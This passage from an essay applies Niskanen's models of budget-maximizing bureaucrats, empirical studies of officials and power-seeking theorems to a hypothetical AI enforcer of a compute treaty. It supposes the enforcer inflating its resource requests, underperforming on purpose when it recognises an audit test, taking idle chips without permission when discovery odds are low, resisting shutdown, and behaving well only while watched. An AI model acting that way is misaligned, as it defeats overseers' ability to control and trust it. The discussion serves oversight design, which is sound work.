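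The menu also needs a column for the service's value to the council, which cannot be metered. The council's valuation depends on how likely it thinks a breach is, and much of its information about that would come from the enforcer. Niskanen's models give the bureau an advantage in knowing costs and assume that the sponsor knows what the service is worth. An AI enforcer's advantage could instead be in knowing what the service is worth, in which case exact cost figures would not stop the council from buying too much.

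### Rival bids

Niskanen's preferred remedy was competition between bureaus. In 1975 he added that the rival need not be a separate bureau, since the option of replacing a bureau's managers also limits what it can extract. Suppose an outside supplier would do any number of inspections for 100 each, while the bureau's own costs start at 75. By his formula, the slack maximizer wastes at most (100 − 75)/(100 + 75), or 14% of its least cost. Without a rival, it wastes 65% at *a* = 200.

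In Miller and Moe's model, rivalry among bureaus moves the outcome from the middle column of the earlier table to the last one, because the bids reveal costs even if the council continues to disclose its demand. Conybeare thinks the mere possibility of a rival may be enough to restrain a bureau, and that bureaus doing quite different work may restrain one another if they compete for the same money. He disputes Niskanen's claim that competition makes bureaus cheaper without reducing overproduction, and attributes that claim to an assumption that the reviewing committee shares the bureaus' interests. He also lists disadvantages of competition: the sponsor has more suppliers to monitor, the bureaus may spend money advertising themselves, small suppliers may lose economies of scale, and rivals may collude.

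Niskanen's point about different managers suggests an easier kind of competition if governments refuse to open their server logs to a second enforcer. The operator could run a second model on the same records, inside the same secure site, and ask it what budget it would need, so no state would have to expose anything to a new organisation. The comparison would be of little use if both models came from one developer and shared the same errors, or if they could coordinate their bids.

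Specialized hardware could weaken the effect. Conybeare argues that resources with no other use make any change in output more expensive, because a bureau that shrinks cannot sell them. The fictional Consensus-1 runs on chips that can run nothing else. If a council had already bought these chips, a rival's offer to do the job with half as many would save the council less than expected.

### Audits

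In Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe's 1975 model, as Niskanen describes it, the sponsor can pay for checks that reduce the bureau's advantage, such as direct observation, a duplicate bureau, or information from the bureau's junior staff. The sponsor adds checks until the next one would cost as much as it saves, so some slack always remains.

Suppose the first check saves four times its cost and each later check saves a little less, until there is nothing left to find. The council stops after three-quarters of the possible checks. Of the 5,208 in slack, it spends 1,953 on checking, leaves 326 in place and recovers a net 2,930. If the first check saved a hundred times its cost, which is imaginable when software keeps the records, the council would spend about 103 on checking and recover nearly all the rest.

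Later work treats the audit as a contest between bureaus that can misstate their costs and sponsors that can pay to check (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen 1985; Banks 1989). An enforcer that needs 800 chips and asks for 1,200 gains 400 if nobody checks. If the council punishes a discovered lie by granting nothing, the enforcer loses 800, so on average it gains from padding its request only if the council checks fewer than one request in three. That punishment would also leave the treaty without an enforcer, so the council might not dare to use it. If checks are cheap and automatic, the council can avoid this problem by examining every request and granting only the 800 chips the enforcer needs.

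Compute logs alone would not show how much compute the enforcer needed, because they record only what it used. If it kept 1,200 chips busy all day, the logs would show no idle capacity, even if 800 chips would have caught the same breaches. With software, unlike with a ministry, the council could rerun last month's analysis on 800 chips and check whether the system missed any breach that auditors had planted in the records. The test would mislead the council if the enforcer recognised it and deliberately did worse.

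Breton and Wintrobe expected sponsors to find oversupply easier to control than inefficiency, so that most of the remaining loss would be waste. With an AI enforcer, inefficiency could well be the easier of the two to control. A meter can reveal idle or duplicated computing, while deciding whether the 150th inspection was worth making takes judgement. Audits would then work well on a slack maximizer. They would do almost nothing about a zealot, which has no slack to find, unless the council could use the cost figures to demand a smaller programme.

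### What happens if the council refuses

In his reassessment, Niskanen also dropped the assumption that the sponsor gets nothing if it refuses the bureau's offer. As a former budget official, he knew that negotiations usually start from an existing budget, often last year's. He credited Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal with showing that the approved budget rises as the fallback budget drops further below what the deciding voter wants.

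Using Niskanen's curves, suppose that if the council refuses the enforcer's offer, the enforcer still carries out 50 inspections at their least cost of 4,375. The council values these at 8,750, a gain of 4,375, so it would reject any offer that gave it a smaller gain. A budget maximizer or a zealot could then obtain 116.7 inspections, down from 166.7. The slack maximizer would still produce 83.3, but its slack would drop from 5,208 to 833.

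A treaty clause that ends the enforcer's funding each year unless the council renews it can weaken the council's bargaining position, even though it looks like a strict control. If the council regards a year without enforcement as unacceptable, it has to accept whatever package the enforcer proposes. A modest standing budget that continues if the council rejects an increase would put the council in a better position to refuse.

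## What studies of human agencies found

In Niskanen's argument, officials want larger budgets because they gain from them, so they ask for more than the public would choose, and sponsors who don't know what the work costs agree to pay. A study can refute one of these claims without refuting the others, so it matters which one the study tested.

*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects much of the early research. The volume grew out of an April 1989 conference in Montreal and includes Niskanen's reflection on his own book, along with chapters on officials' careers, voting and political attitudes, on public-sector unions, and on whether a model of American agencies fits European ones. In several later studies, researchers asked officials directly what they wanted.

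### What officials say they want

Julie Dolan, in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002), compared the spending preferences of the American public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career officials of the federal government. She collected data on 15 programmes in 1996 and 1997. As Government Executive (2002) reported, 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, but fewer than 10% of the executives did. The environment and foreign aid were the only items on which the executives were keener to spend than the public.

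Executives at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which fall within their own department's work. They thought public schools deserved an increase more than those areas did. Dolan argued that self-serving budget maximizers would have much more clearly favoured their own programmes over other departments'.

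Her comparison with the public is the weaker part of this evidence. As she acknowledged, Americans tell pollsters that government is wasteful and then ask for more spending on one programme after another. Senior officials also know more about how much the government already spends. The gap between the two groups may therefore reflect the public answering without thinking about cost, rather than officials being unusually frugal. The comparison between an official's own department and other departments largely avoids this problem.

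Niskanen's model is about the head of an agency, but most of Dolan's senior executives did not run one. *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) used eight surveys of the heads of American state agencies from between 1964 and 1998. Their answers varied widely within each survey year and shifted over the decades. A substantial proportion wanted no expansion of their own programmes and spending, or none in the state's overall budget.

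Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, examined what distinguishes officials who want no growth. They analysed eight surveys from 1974 to 2008, covering about 9,500 state administrators. Personal characteristics and attitudes mattered, but so did the governor, the groups the agency served, the state's budget rules and the condition of its finances. Some of these influences lasted throughout the period, and others for only part of it. The periods covered by the two studies overlap by more than twenty years, so the studies do not independently confirm each other.

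Both studies contradict the claim that every agency head wants the largest possible budget. The officials ranged from budget minimizers to maximizers, so the studies do not show that few want growth. Government as a whole could still grow if agencies with ambitious heads expanded and the rest stayed the same size.

These surveys are also a poor test of the theory Niskanen later adopted, in which officials want slack. On the curves used earlier, an official who maximizes slack could waste almost 40% of his programme's budget and still truthfully tell a researcher that the programme should not expand. A more revealing question would be whether the agency could do its present work for less.

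### What they ask for and what they choose

The obvious objection to all this evidence is that officials face no consequences for their survey answers. Arapis and Bowling distinguish preferences from budget requests, and note that administrators may ask for more or less money than they want for strategic reasons. An agency head who wants a budget of 100 and expects the governor to cut every request by a tenth will ask for about 111. Another who wants to expand may ask for no increase when the state is short of money.

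Actual requests are therefore better evidence of pressure on the sponsor, but they don't directly measure what the official wants. In one old description of US federal budgeting, each agency asks for a fixed multiple of what Congress last granted it. If that multiple is above one, and Congress grants most of what the agency asks for, requests rise every year even if nothing else changes. A budget office's rule of thumb can thus explain this growth, which Niskanen's 1968 model could not, whether or not anyone in the agency wants it to grow.

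Researchers can get closer to officials' real priorities by making them choose between options. In *What are the priorities of bureaucrats?*, Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues (2024) contacted about 8,500 officials who buy goods and services for public bodies in Finland and Germany, and 933 completed the survey. Each official repeatedly chose between two hypothetical outcomes of a tender, in which firms bid for a contract. The outcomes varied randomly and independently in price, promised quality, number of bids, the winner's past performance, whether anyone had gone to court, and whether the winner was local, so the researchers could measure how much each feature affected the choice.

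The officials cared most about avoiding a firm that had performed badly before. Their aversion to an unexpectedly high price was about two-thirds as strong, and they cared much less about getting an unexpectedly low one. When the researchers asked them directly, they ranked quality first, so direct questions would have given the wrong order even if the officials answered honestly.

The results suggest that officials care what things cost. This is consistent with oversupply, because a zealot also dislikes high prices, which leave less money for output. Tukiainen and colleagues suggest that fear of criticism may explain why officials avoid bad outcomes more eagerly than they pursue good ones. Such officials would prevent cost overruns but might leave existing slack alone, since nobody criticises them for failing to look for savings.

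The officials made hypothetical purchases for their agencies rather than negotiating the agencies' budgets. Their answers varied little with career concerns or the size of the office, and most officials thought their own priorities matched their office's. The survey could not show whether they held those priorities before they joined or learned them at work.

### Whether larger agencies pay better

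The best data on what officials gain when their agencies grow come from Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap. Their first study, *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989), used a random sample of federal white-collar employees and found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and its salaries.

Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, describe the test in more detail. Using samples of 15,000 employees in 1980 and in 1985, and allowing for individual differences, they estimated how much earnings had changed in each of 45 agencies and compared those changes with the growth of the agencies' workforces. They found a significant positive effect in only one of many versions of the test, and it was tiny. An agency would have had to double in size for its salaries to rise by 4.4% relative to an agency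 that did not grow. The effect was no longer significant when they left out the Department of Defense.

The civil service rules explain why. Federal promotion depends heavily on seniority, so people who meet the requirements often move up whether or not their agency grows. Congress sets pay increases through a national scale, regardless of an agency's size. Outsiders can also enter at many grades, so new senior posts do not necessarily go to existing staff.

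Johnson and Libecap tested whether growth raises pay across the whole government, even if it does not in a single agency. They found no significant relationship between the pay increases that Congress legislated from 1949 to 1990 and growth in the number of employees nationally. Over the same period, state and local government employment grew by 292% and federal employment by only 63%, yet federal pay stayed between 1.22 and 1.39 times state and local pay.

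Researchers also checked whether officials vote as though they had a stake in bigger government. Downs predicted that government employees would be especially likely to vote because their incomes depend on the result.

| | Federal | State | Local | Private sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout, 1984 | 77.1% | 81.3% | 85.8% | 65.2% |
| Turnout, 1986 | 55.4% | 69.1% | 72.4% | 46.7% |
| Effect of government job on chance of voting, 1984 | +1.6% | +4.0% | +6.2% | baseline |
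| Effect of government job on chance of voting, 1986 | −1.1% | +9.1% | +9.1% | baseline |

The last two rows adjust for education, age, earnings and other personal traits. Federal employees vote more than private-sector employees mainly because of those traits, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant. State and local employees do vote more than comparable people in the private sector. Johnson and Libecap suggest that state and local employees had more to lose, because fewer of them had civil service protection from politicians who wanted to replace them.

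Officials do not consistently vote for expansion either. Johnson and Libecap cite a Michigan survey in which both state employees and the general electorate wanted less state spending. State and local employees did want slightly more local spending, while private-sector voters wanted less of it. Johnson and Libecap also cite work by Blais, Blake and Dion, who treated a vote for the Democratic Party as a vote for bigger government. Public employees in the United States leaned towards the Democrats, but the link was modest at best.

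### What the pay evidence leaves open

Johnson and Libecap studied ordinary staff, not the senior officials who make the budget offer. *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, another chapter of their book, warns against treating the bureaucracy as a single body, because it includes both political appointees and career employees.

Pay may rise with an organisation's size for the person at the top, even though it does not for officials further down. Boyle and Rademaker (2016), in *Are bureaucrats really paid like bureaucrats?*, found that the senior public servants in their sample earned more for expanding the organisations they managed. The extra pay could be a fair return for harder work, since larger organisations may be harder to run or provide better services. Boyle and Rademaker could not definitively rule this out, but they judged that their evidence fitted a reward for "empire-building"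 better.

Officials may also value size for reasons that a study of salaries cannot detect. Tepe and Vanhuysse point out in *Are future bureaucrats more prosocial?* that officials have little influence over their own salaries, so theories of self-interested bureaucrats rely mostly on other rewards, such as more subordinates, a larger budget or a larger office.

The weakness of one selfish motive also does not show that officials are public-spirited. VoegelinView's *Self-Interest and Public Interest in Western Politics*, a review of a book by Leif Lewin, criticises a similar inference about voters. Lewin had shown that people do not vote according to changes in their own finances, and he concluded that they vote for the public good. According to the review, they may instead be voting for the interests of their class or occupation.

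Employees can also gain without their agency growing. Federal supervisors often assigned jobs to higher pay grades than the work justified, and in 1983 the government's personnel office estimated that 14.3% of the positions it audited were graded too highly. Johnson and Libecap calculated that, between 1980 and 1985, this practice added 3% to the typical employee's salary beyond what Congress had authorised. They also estimated that an agency would have had to grow by well over half to raise pay that much. Congress, the agencies' sponsor, heard about the practice repeatedly but made no real effort to stop it. This fits Niskanen's revised theory better than his original one, since supervisors used their discretion over money to benefit staff.

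### How budgets respond to costs and controls

The model also predicts how an agency's budget changes when its service becomes cheaper, which researchers can check without asking anyone about motives. Economists call demand elastic if a 1% fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 1%, so that total spending rises.

In the budget-constrained region of Niskanen's model, demand must look elastic. The sponsor pays an average price of *p* = *a* − *bQ*/2 per unit, and the elasticity at that price is *p*/(*a* − *p*). As long as the last unit has value to the sponsor, *p* is more than half of *a*, so the elasticity is greater than 1. In the earlier example, lowering *c* from 100 to 75 cut the average cost of an inspection by 12.5% and raised the number of inspections by 25%.

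The estimates of demand for public services available in 1981, when the first direct test of the model appeared, did not support this prediction or the model's implications about how government hiring responds to wages.

This failure is more of a problem for the all-or-nothing offer than for any assumption about what officials want, because a slack maximizer that could make the same offer would also collect the full worth of the package, and its budget would rise as costs fell. The prediction does not apply to bureaus in the demand-constrained region, where falling costs leave output and budget unchanged. The estimates could therefore be consistent with the model if most of the agencies in them were demand-constrained, but Niskanen had not claimed that they were.

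Evidence on the growth of government is more compatible with the model. Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, notes that by the 1970s the public sector accounted for more than half of national output in many Western democracies. He cites a 1977 analysis by Thomas Borcherding, who related government growth to income, wealth and population and concluded that rising public demand explained only about half of the growth. Officials may have caused some of the rest, but so may legislators, unions or rising costs. If Borcherding's variables measured demand badly, the unexplained half is partly measurement error.

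Real sponsors are less passive than the one in Niskanen's equations. *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"* (Cornejo Rallo, 2021) describes how Chile's budget office controls agencies. Each agency's budget comes with legally binding notes, one of which limits the number of staff. A separate limit applies to total spending on staff. Cornejo Rallo argues that Niskanen's idea remains relevant because these controls presuppose budget-maximizing officials. The controls are good evidence of what the budget office fears, but they cannot show how officials would behave without them.

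His account of how agencies work within the limits is more informative. The head of a Chilean agency can move contract staff to a higher pay grade, and may do so because a staff association presses him, because people are leaving for better pay elsewhere, or because he thinks their pay is unfair. He can have any of these reasons without wanting a bigger agency. The salaries the agency saves while it replaces people who resign can cover the higher grades for a while, but over the long run the same number of people cost more and the budget rises. In 2020, Chile began to require agencies to get their planned regradings approved in advance, and then suspended pay improvements altogether when the pandemic came.

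### Commitment to the work

Some research suggests that commitment makes officials ask for more resources, and some suggests that it makes them ask for fewer. This matters because an AI enforcer would resemble a committed official more than a career-minded one.

Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, studied the budget aims of state agency heads. Those motivated by a broad public interest, or by accountability and transparency, tended to want less budget growth. Burke also argues that openness about budgets and programmes reduces the information advantage that Niskanen's model depends on.

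By contrast, *Pro-social motivation, effort and the call to public service* cites an argument by Canice Prendergast that officials who care about others can be too generous to the people their programme serves. For instance, a caseworker who sympathises with applicants may approve too many claims. Niskanen's zealot similarly overvalues output.

The two findings are compatible if the officials care about different things. Burke's agency heads considered the general public, including people who would rather have lower taxes or better roads, while Prendergast's officials care especially about their own clients. On this reading, which neither source tests, commitment pushes the budget up when officials are committed only to the programme's purpose, and restrains them when they also care about the people who pay for the programme and lose other services to it.

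The experimental evidence is too limited to settle the question. Tepe and Vanhuysse ran experiments with real money on more than 250 university students in Germany. Students of public administration behaved more altruistically than other students after controlling for scores on a survey of public service motivation, but those scores were not associated with studying public administration. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Approaches on Public Service Motivation* examined 26 published studies and found that only one both measured the motivation through an experiment and applied a treatment to change it. Most relied on self-reports, and most used students. Altruism in a laboratory game also does not show how large a budget someone would request, because an altruist might ask for less money to spare taxpayers or more to help clients.

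### Which findings carry over to an AI enforcer

None of these studies looked at a machine, so anything they imply about an AI enforcer is inference.

The research on pay and careers is the least relevant to an AI enforcer, which has neither. Johnson and Libecap's findings are more useful for judging the people who run it. Secretariat staff with a fixed pay scale and strong job protection would gain little in salary from a larger programme, except perhaps at the top, where Boyle and Rademaker found a reward for size. A private operator could be different, since Johnson and Libecap cite evidence that salaries rise with growth in large private firms.

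The surveys are reassuring about human officials, but the same may not hold for an AI system with narrow concerns. The officials at Health and Human Services could compare their own programmes with public schools because they knew about schools and cared about them. An enforcer whose mandate mentions only illegal training runs might have nothing comparable to weigh against another thousand chips. It could still show restraint if its training had given it wider concerns, or if its mandate required it to consider the burden on member states. The council should not assume that an enforcer will limit its own demands without such provisions.

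The evidence on sponsors applies best to an AI enforcer, because it does not depend on whether a person or an AI is asking for resources. Chile's experience suggests how a limit can fail. If the treaty council capped the enforcer at 800 chips but let the operator choose the chip model, the operator could replace them with chips twice as fast. The enforcer would then have the capacity of 1,600 of the old chips, at a higher cost, without breaking the cap. A cap on total computing operations would prevent this, although the operator might then press for something the cap did not count, such as more sensors.

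The method that Tukiainen and colleagues used could also work well on an AI enforcer. The council could give the system many pairs of yearly programmes that differed at random in the number of chips, the share of breaches caught and the number of confidential logs that states had to open. This would be a better test than asking the system whether it wanted more compute, because a direct answer would be as unreliable as an official's. If the system preferred 1,200 chips to 800 even when both programmes caught the same breaches and opened the same logs, it would value compute itself. If it preferred 1,200 only when they caught more breaches, it would be behaving like a zealot, and the council could find out how many extra logs it would make states open to catch one more breach in a hundred. Niskanen's model needs that kind of figure for every official, and no study of human agency heads has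 supplied it. The choices would still be hypothetical, and the system might choose differently when it could actually obtain the chips.

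## The case that an AI would seek resources to serve its goal

An enforcer that wants 1,200 chips only because they would help it catch more breaches values them instrumentally, as a means to a further goal. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argue that certain means would serve almost any final goal, including staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring information and resources. The claim that agents with different final goals would converge on these means is called the instrumental convergence thesis.

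Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives Bostrom's definition. A convergent instrumental goal is something that makes success more likely for agents with very different final goals, in very different situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. For resources, the argument runs as follows:

1. More resources raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal.
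2. A capable agent can work this out, and it chooses whatever best serves its final goal.
3. A capable agent with almost any final goal will therefore seek more resources.

Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence has no intrinsic connection to any particular final goal. If he is right, making a system more intelligent does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power.

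In Niskanen's model, officials seek larger budgets because they benefit personally. An AI would need no interest in salary, reputation or size to seek resources, because resources would help it achieve its goal. Some critics reply that people seek power because evolution favoured it, and that AI systems do not share that history. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, answers that the argument doesn't assume AI systems resemble humans, only that power is useful for pursuing objectives. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, that humans evolved without anyone trying to prevent power-seeking, while developers who try to prevent it in AI may not find it very hard.

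The two accounts predict different behaviour. If a log file would reveal as much as analysis run on a thousand chips, an ambitious official would still prefer the chips, because they enlarge his budget. An agent that wanted chips only for detection would be indifferent between the two, and would have no reason to keep chips that no longer helped.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically, using Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds made up of situations called states. The agent's actions move it between states, and each state gives it a reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

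In a smaller world than the paper's, an agent can either shut itself down for good or enter a room and stay forever in one of two places, A or B. It cares only about its average reward over the long run. The three final states (off, A and B) carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the optimal policy avoids shutdown. If the room had 99 places to stay, avoiding shutdown would be optimal in 99% of the possible orders. This happens even though nothing in the example gives the agent a wish to survive, because shutdown is only one of many final states and so is rarely the best.

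Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by the reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state expects a reward of 1/2, and an agent that can choose the better of two states expects 2/3.

Turner and colleagues' general results apply when the possibilities opened up by one action include a relabelled copy of those opened up by another. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that favours the larger. Hence, among all the ways of reassigning a given set of rewards to states, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. "Most" goals in the theorems therefore refers to a count of possible goals. That count gives the probability that a real system's goal favours the larger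 set only if training is about equally likely to produce each goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that finding one without bad incentives may be hard.

Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that agents who care about the distant future almost as much as the present would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

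They also show that if an agent can reliably move back and forth between two states in a single step, its power in the two is nearly the same. The difference is at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference cannot exceed 0.01. By analogy, an enforcer that could borrow extra chips within the hour whenever it needed them would gain little from holding them all year. It would have much more reason to hoard chips if a council voted on its compute once a year.

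The 2019 theorems assume optimal agents in a finite world that they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to a wide range of other decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states explicitly that the theory predicts power-seeking insofar as a trained system actually optimizes the reward it was trained on.

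Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theory to trained agents. They assume that an agent learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. For instance, if an enforcer never ran out of sites to check during its trials, its record would fit "inspect until the term ends" and "inspect for as long as possible" equally well. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it the choice. The few experiments on how training affects such tendencies do not show a steady rise. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, found that the share of one small language model's answers with this kind of reasoning rose from 25% to 46% and then fell to 12%.

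### Whether agents seek power by default

Tarsney's version drops the assumption that agents collect rewards over time. He describes an agent's position by the probabilities it could give to different outcomes, and counts it as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. He then asks what an agent with randomly generated goals would choose. "Random" means that no outcome is favored in advance, that any pattern of preferences is possible, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

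If one option offers everything that another does and something more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends the agent's reach in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will run some risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute come close to extending an agent's reach in every direction, since they help with whatever it is trying to achieve, though he admits that the comparison is heavily idealized. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Sensors and access to logs would be free information if the enforcer did not have to pay for them.

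Most real choices involve tradeoffs, and the theory may predict nothing about them. Tarsney proves this with a case that is easy to follow with three outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate one outcome of its choice, leaving the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless has an expected value of 1 from the first option and 4/5 from the second, while an agent that finds one perfect and two worthless has 1/2 and 3/5. Predicting which option such agents would usually prefer therefore requires knowing what their goals are like.

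Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little about agents with many rivals, for whom pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things they want. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An enforcer with 800 chips, overseen by a council of suspicious governments, belongs in the first group. The fictional Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips, is much closer to the second.

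### Objections and replies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from agents with randomly selected desires, and finds that rationality biases them towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving their present desires. Thorstad, another critic of the thesis, reports a third bias, towards keeping options open. Gallow does not find a bias towards power. He also warns that a careless definition can make the thesis true but uninteresting. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, everyone has a use for it. Tarsney replies that even simple results are informative, because they imply that agents will give something up or take a risk to gain power, and because they cover particular cases such as survival.

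An AI enforcer spends the council's money, so more chips cost it nothing unless its mandate charges it for compute. A firm has a reason to stop buying chips, because each purchase leaves it less money for everything else. The enforcer is therefore closer to Gallow's uninteresting case than almost any human buyer is.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue a resource just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He also finds no good argument that an agent that pursues some power would pursue enough to disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without necessarily destroying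 every competitor.

Thorstad also questions whether counting goals predicts anything. Designers could replace the single "off" state with a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. In the earlier example with 99 places to stay, adding 198 ways of counting sheep would make sheep-counting optimal in two cases out of three. Either designers have an easy way to make agents retire, or a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

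He adds that an agent's values are not precarious merely because other values are possible. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Reversing that preference would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Krakovna and Kramar partly meet this objection by counting only goals that fit the training. Their result still depends on which of those goals training tends to produce, and critics and defenders of the thesis disagree most about that.

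As evidence that training can produce good values, Thorstad says he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the moral problem. It is weaker evidence of how a system would act when it could obtain the resource, much as officials' survey answers are a weak guide to their budget requests.

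In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute a different item on the list, the claim that a rational agent will protect its current goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. A commenter on Southan's LessWrong post about the paper replied that developers may well build systems that care about their present goals being achieved later, partly because people are like that.

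The argument about resources still holds despite the timing problem, since more chips help the enforcer pursue its current goal. But the timing problem weakens one possible reason for wanting extra chips. If the council planned to narrow the mandate next year, rationality alone would not require the enforcer to gather resources now to resist the change.

These objections count more against the general thesis than against its application to an enforcer. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents whose goals nobody knows. A treaty council writes the enforcer's goal down, and it is obvious without a theorem that compute, sensors and access help with catching breaches. The theorems become relevant if training gives the enforcer a somewhat different goal from the one in its mandate. If the enforcer has the intended goal, its demand for resources depends on how the council worded that goal.

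### Goals that never have enough, and goals that do

Assume that 800 chips catch 90% of breaches, and that every further 800 catch nine-tenths of what is still getting through. (These figures are invented, like the others in the treaty example.) Then 1,600 chips catch 99% and 2,400 catch 99.9%. With *C* chips, the share caught is

*D* = 1 − 10^(−*C*/800).

The table gives the number of chips that an enforcer would want under different goals, if it pursued each one exactly.

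| The enforcer's goal | Chips wanted |
|---|---|
| Catch as many breaches as possible | No limit |
| The same, but count every 100 chips as a loss of one percentage point | 1,170 |
| The same, but count every 200 chips as a loss of one percentage point | 1,410 |
| Catch nine in ten on average | 800 |
| Maximize the chance of finding at least 18 of 20 planted breaches | No limit |
| Have a 95% chance of finding at least 18 of 20 planted breaches | 1,100 |

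The enforcer can always do better on the first goal by adding chips. The ten-thousandth chip adds almost nothing, but the enforcer gains nothing by forgoing it, so without a cost term its demand has no limit. A cost term stops it at the point where the next chip adds less than it costs. The cost doesn't have to be precise. Halving it raises demand by only about 240 chips, and setting it ten times too low raises demand by 800.

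A target that the enforcer can meet also limits demand, but such a target is easy to word badly. With 800 chips, an enforcer that catches nine in ten breaches on average has only a 68% chance of finding at least 18 of 20 planted ones. With 1,600 chips, the chance is 99.9%. If its goal is to make success as likely as possible, it will keep asking for chips to raise that chance, and the apparently modest target is as open-ended as "catch everything". The council therefore has to specify what probability of success is enough.

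Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In the case of the planted breaches, one more chip always promotes the enforcer's goal if promoting it means raising its probability by any amount, but the enforcer eventually has enough chips if promoting it means doing what the target requires.

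An end date limits demand in a different way. If the enforcer's goal covers only breaches in the current year, it has no use for a sensor network that takes eighteen months to build, and little reason to care whether the enforcer itself is still running in two years. With no end date, almost any lasting asset eventually contributes more to the goal than it took to acquire. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources also concerns agents with very long horizons. But a one-year enforcer may still seek every available chip this year, so an end date doesn't replace a cost term or an achievable target.

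The council could also give the enforcer a reason to stay within its grant. This would limit what the enforcer uses but not what it requests. Its requests might even grow, since an enforcer that will not take chips beyond its grant can get more only by persuading the council. If its goal rewards detection and gives no weight to honesty, it has a reason to inflate the request. The council would therefore need to give it a separate reason to make accurate requests.

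### From wanting to taking

Suppose the council grants 600 chips, enough to catch 82.2% of breaches, and the enforcer wants 800. The argument so far implies that it has a reason to ask for 200 more. It would take them without permission only if it had the opportunity, expected taking them to serve its goal better than asking or going without, and had no other values or constraints that outweighed the gain.

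Opportunity depends mostly on the operator. The enforcer in the earlier example held inspection credentials at a data centre with 200 idle chips. If its credentials had only let it read logs, it would have had the same reason to use the chips but no way to do so.

Whether taking the 200 chips would serve the enforcer's goal depends on what the council would do if it found out. The chips would raise the detection rate from 82.2% to 90%. If the council would shut the enforcer down at once and catch nothing that year, taking them would serve the goal only if the chance of discovery was below about 8.6%. But if the council would immediately install an equally good replacement with the same 600 chips, an enforcer whose goal is that somebody catches the breaches would lose nothing by being discovered, because the replacement would also catch 82.2%. It would then have reason to take the chips whenever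 there was any chance of getting away with it. An official in the same position would still lose his job if discovered. The enforcer's indifference to who catches the breaches also helps the council, because such an enforcer has no reason to resist being replaced.

The threat of replacement would work better on an enforcer whose goal was to catch the breaches itself, but that enforcer would also have a reason to avoid being switched off. A safer deterrent might be for the council to disregard any breach the enforcer found with chips it had no right to use. If the enforcer's goal was to produce findings the council would accept, taking those chips would not help it.

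The calculation also depends on what the system believes about its supervisors. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with broad and misaligned goals would behave as people prefer for as long as it expected them to penalize anything else, as it usually would during training. Once it recognised that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If such an enforcer took no chips in any trial, that could show only that it expected the supervisors to notice.

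Thorstad's bank robbery example illustrates the remaining premise. An early model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which Thorstad (2024) describes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, quantifies it. Their agent divides the world into regions and moves resources to wherever they produce the most value. It strips a region of resources whenever it does not care about the region and doing so yields a net gain. If it does care, but no change in the region could matter to it by more than some amount *c*, it still strips the region once the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*.

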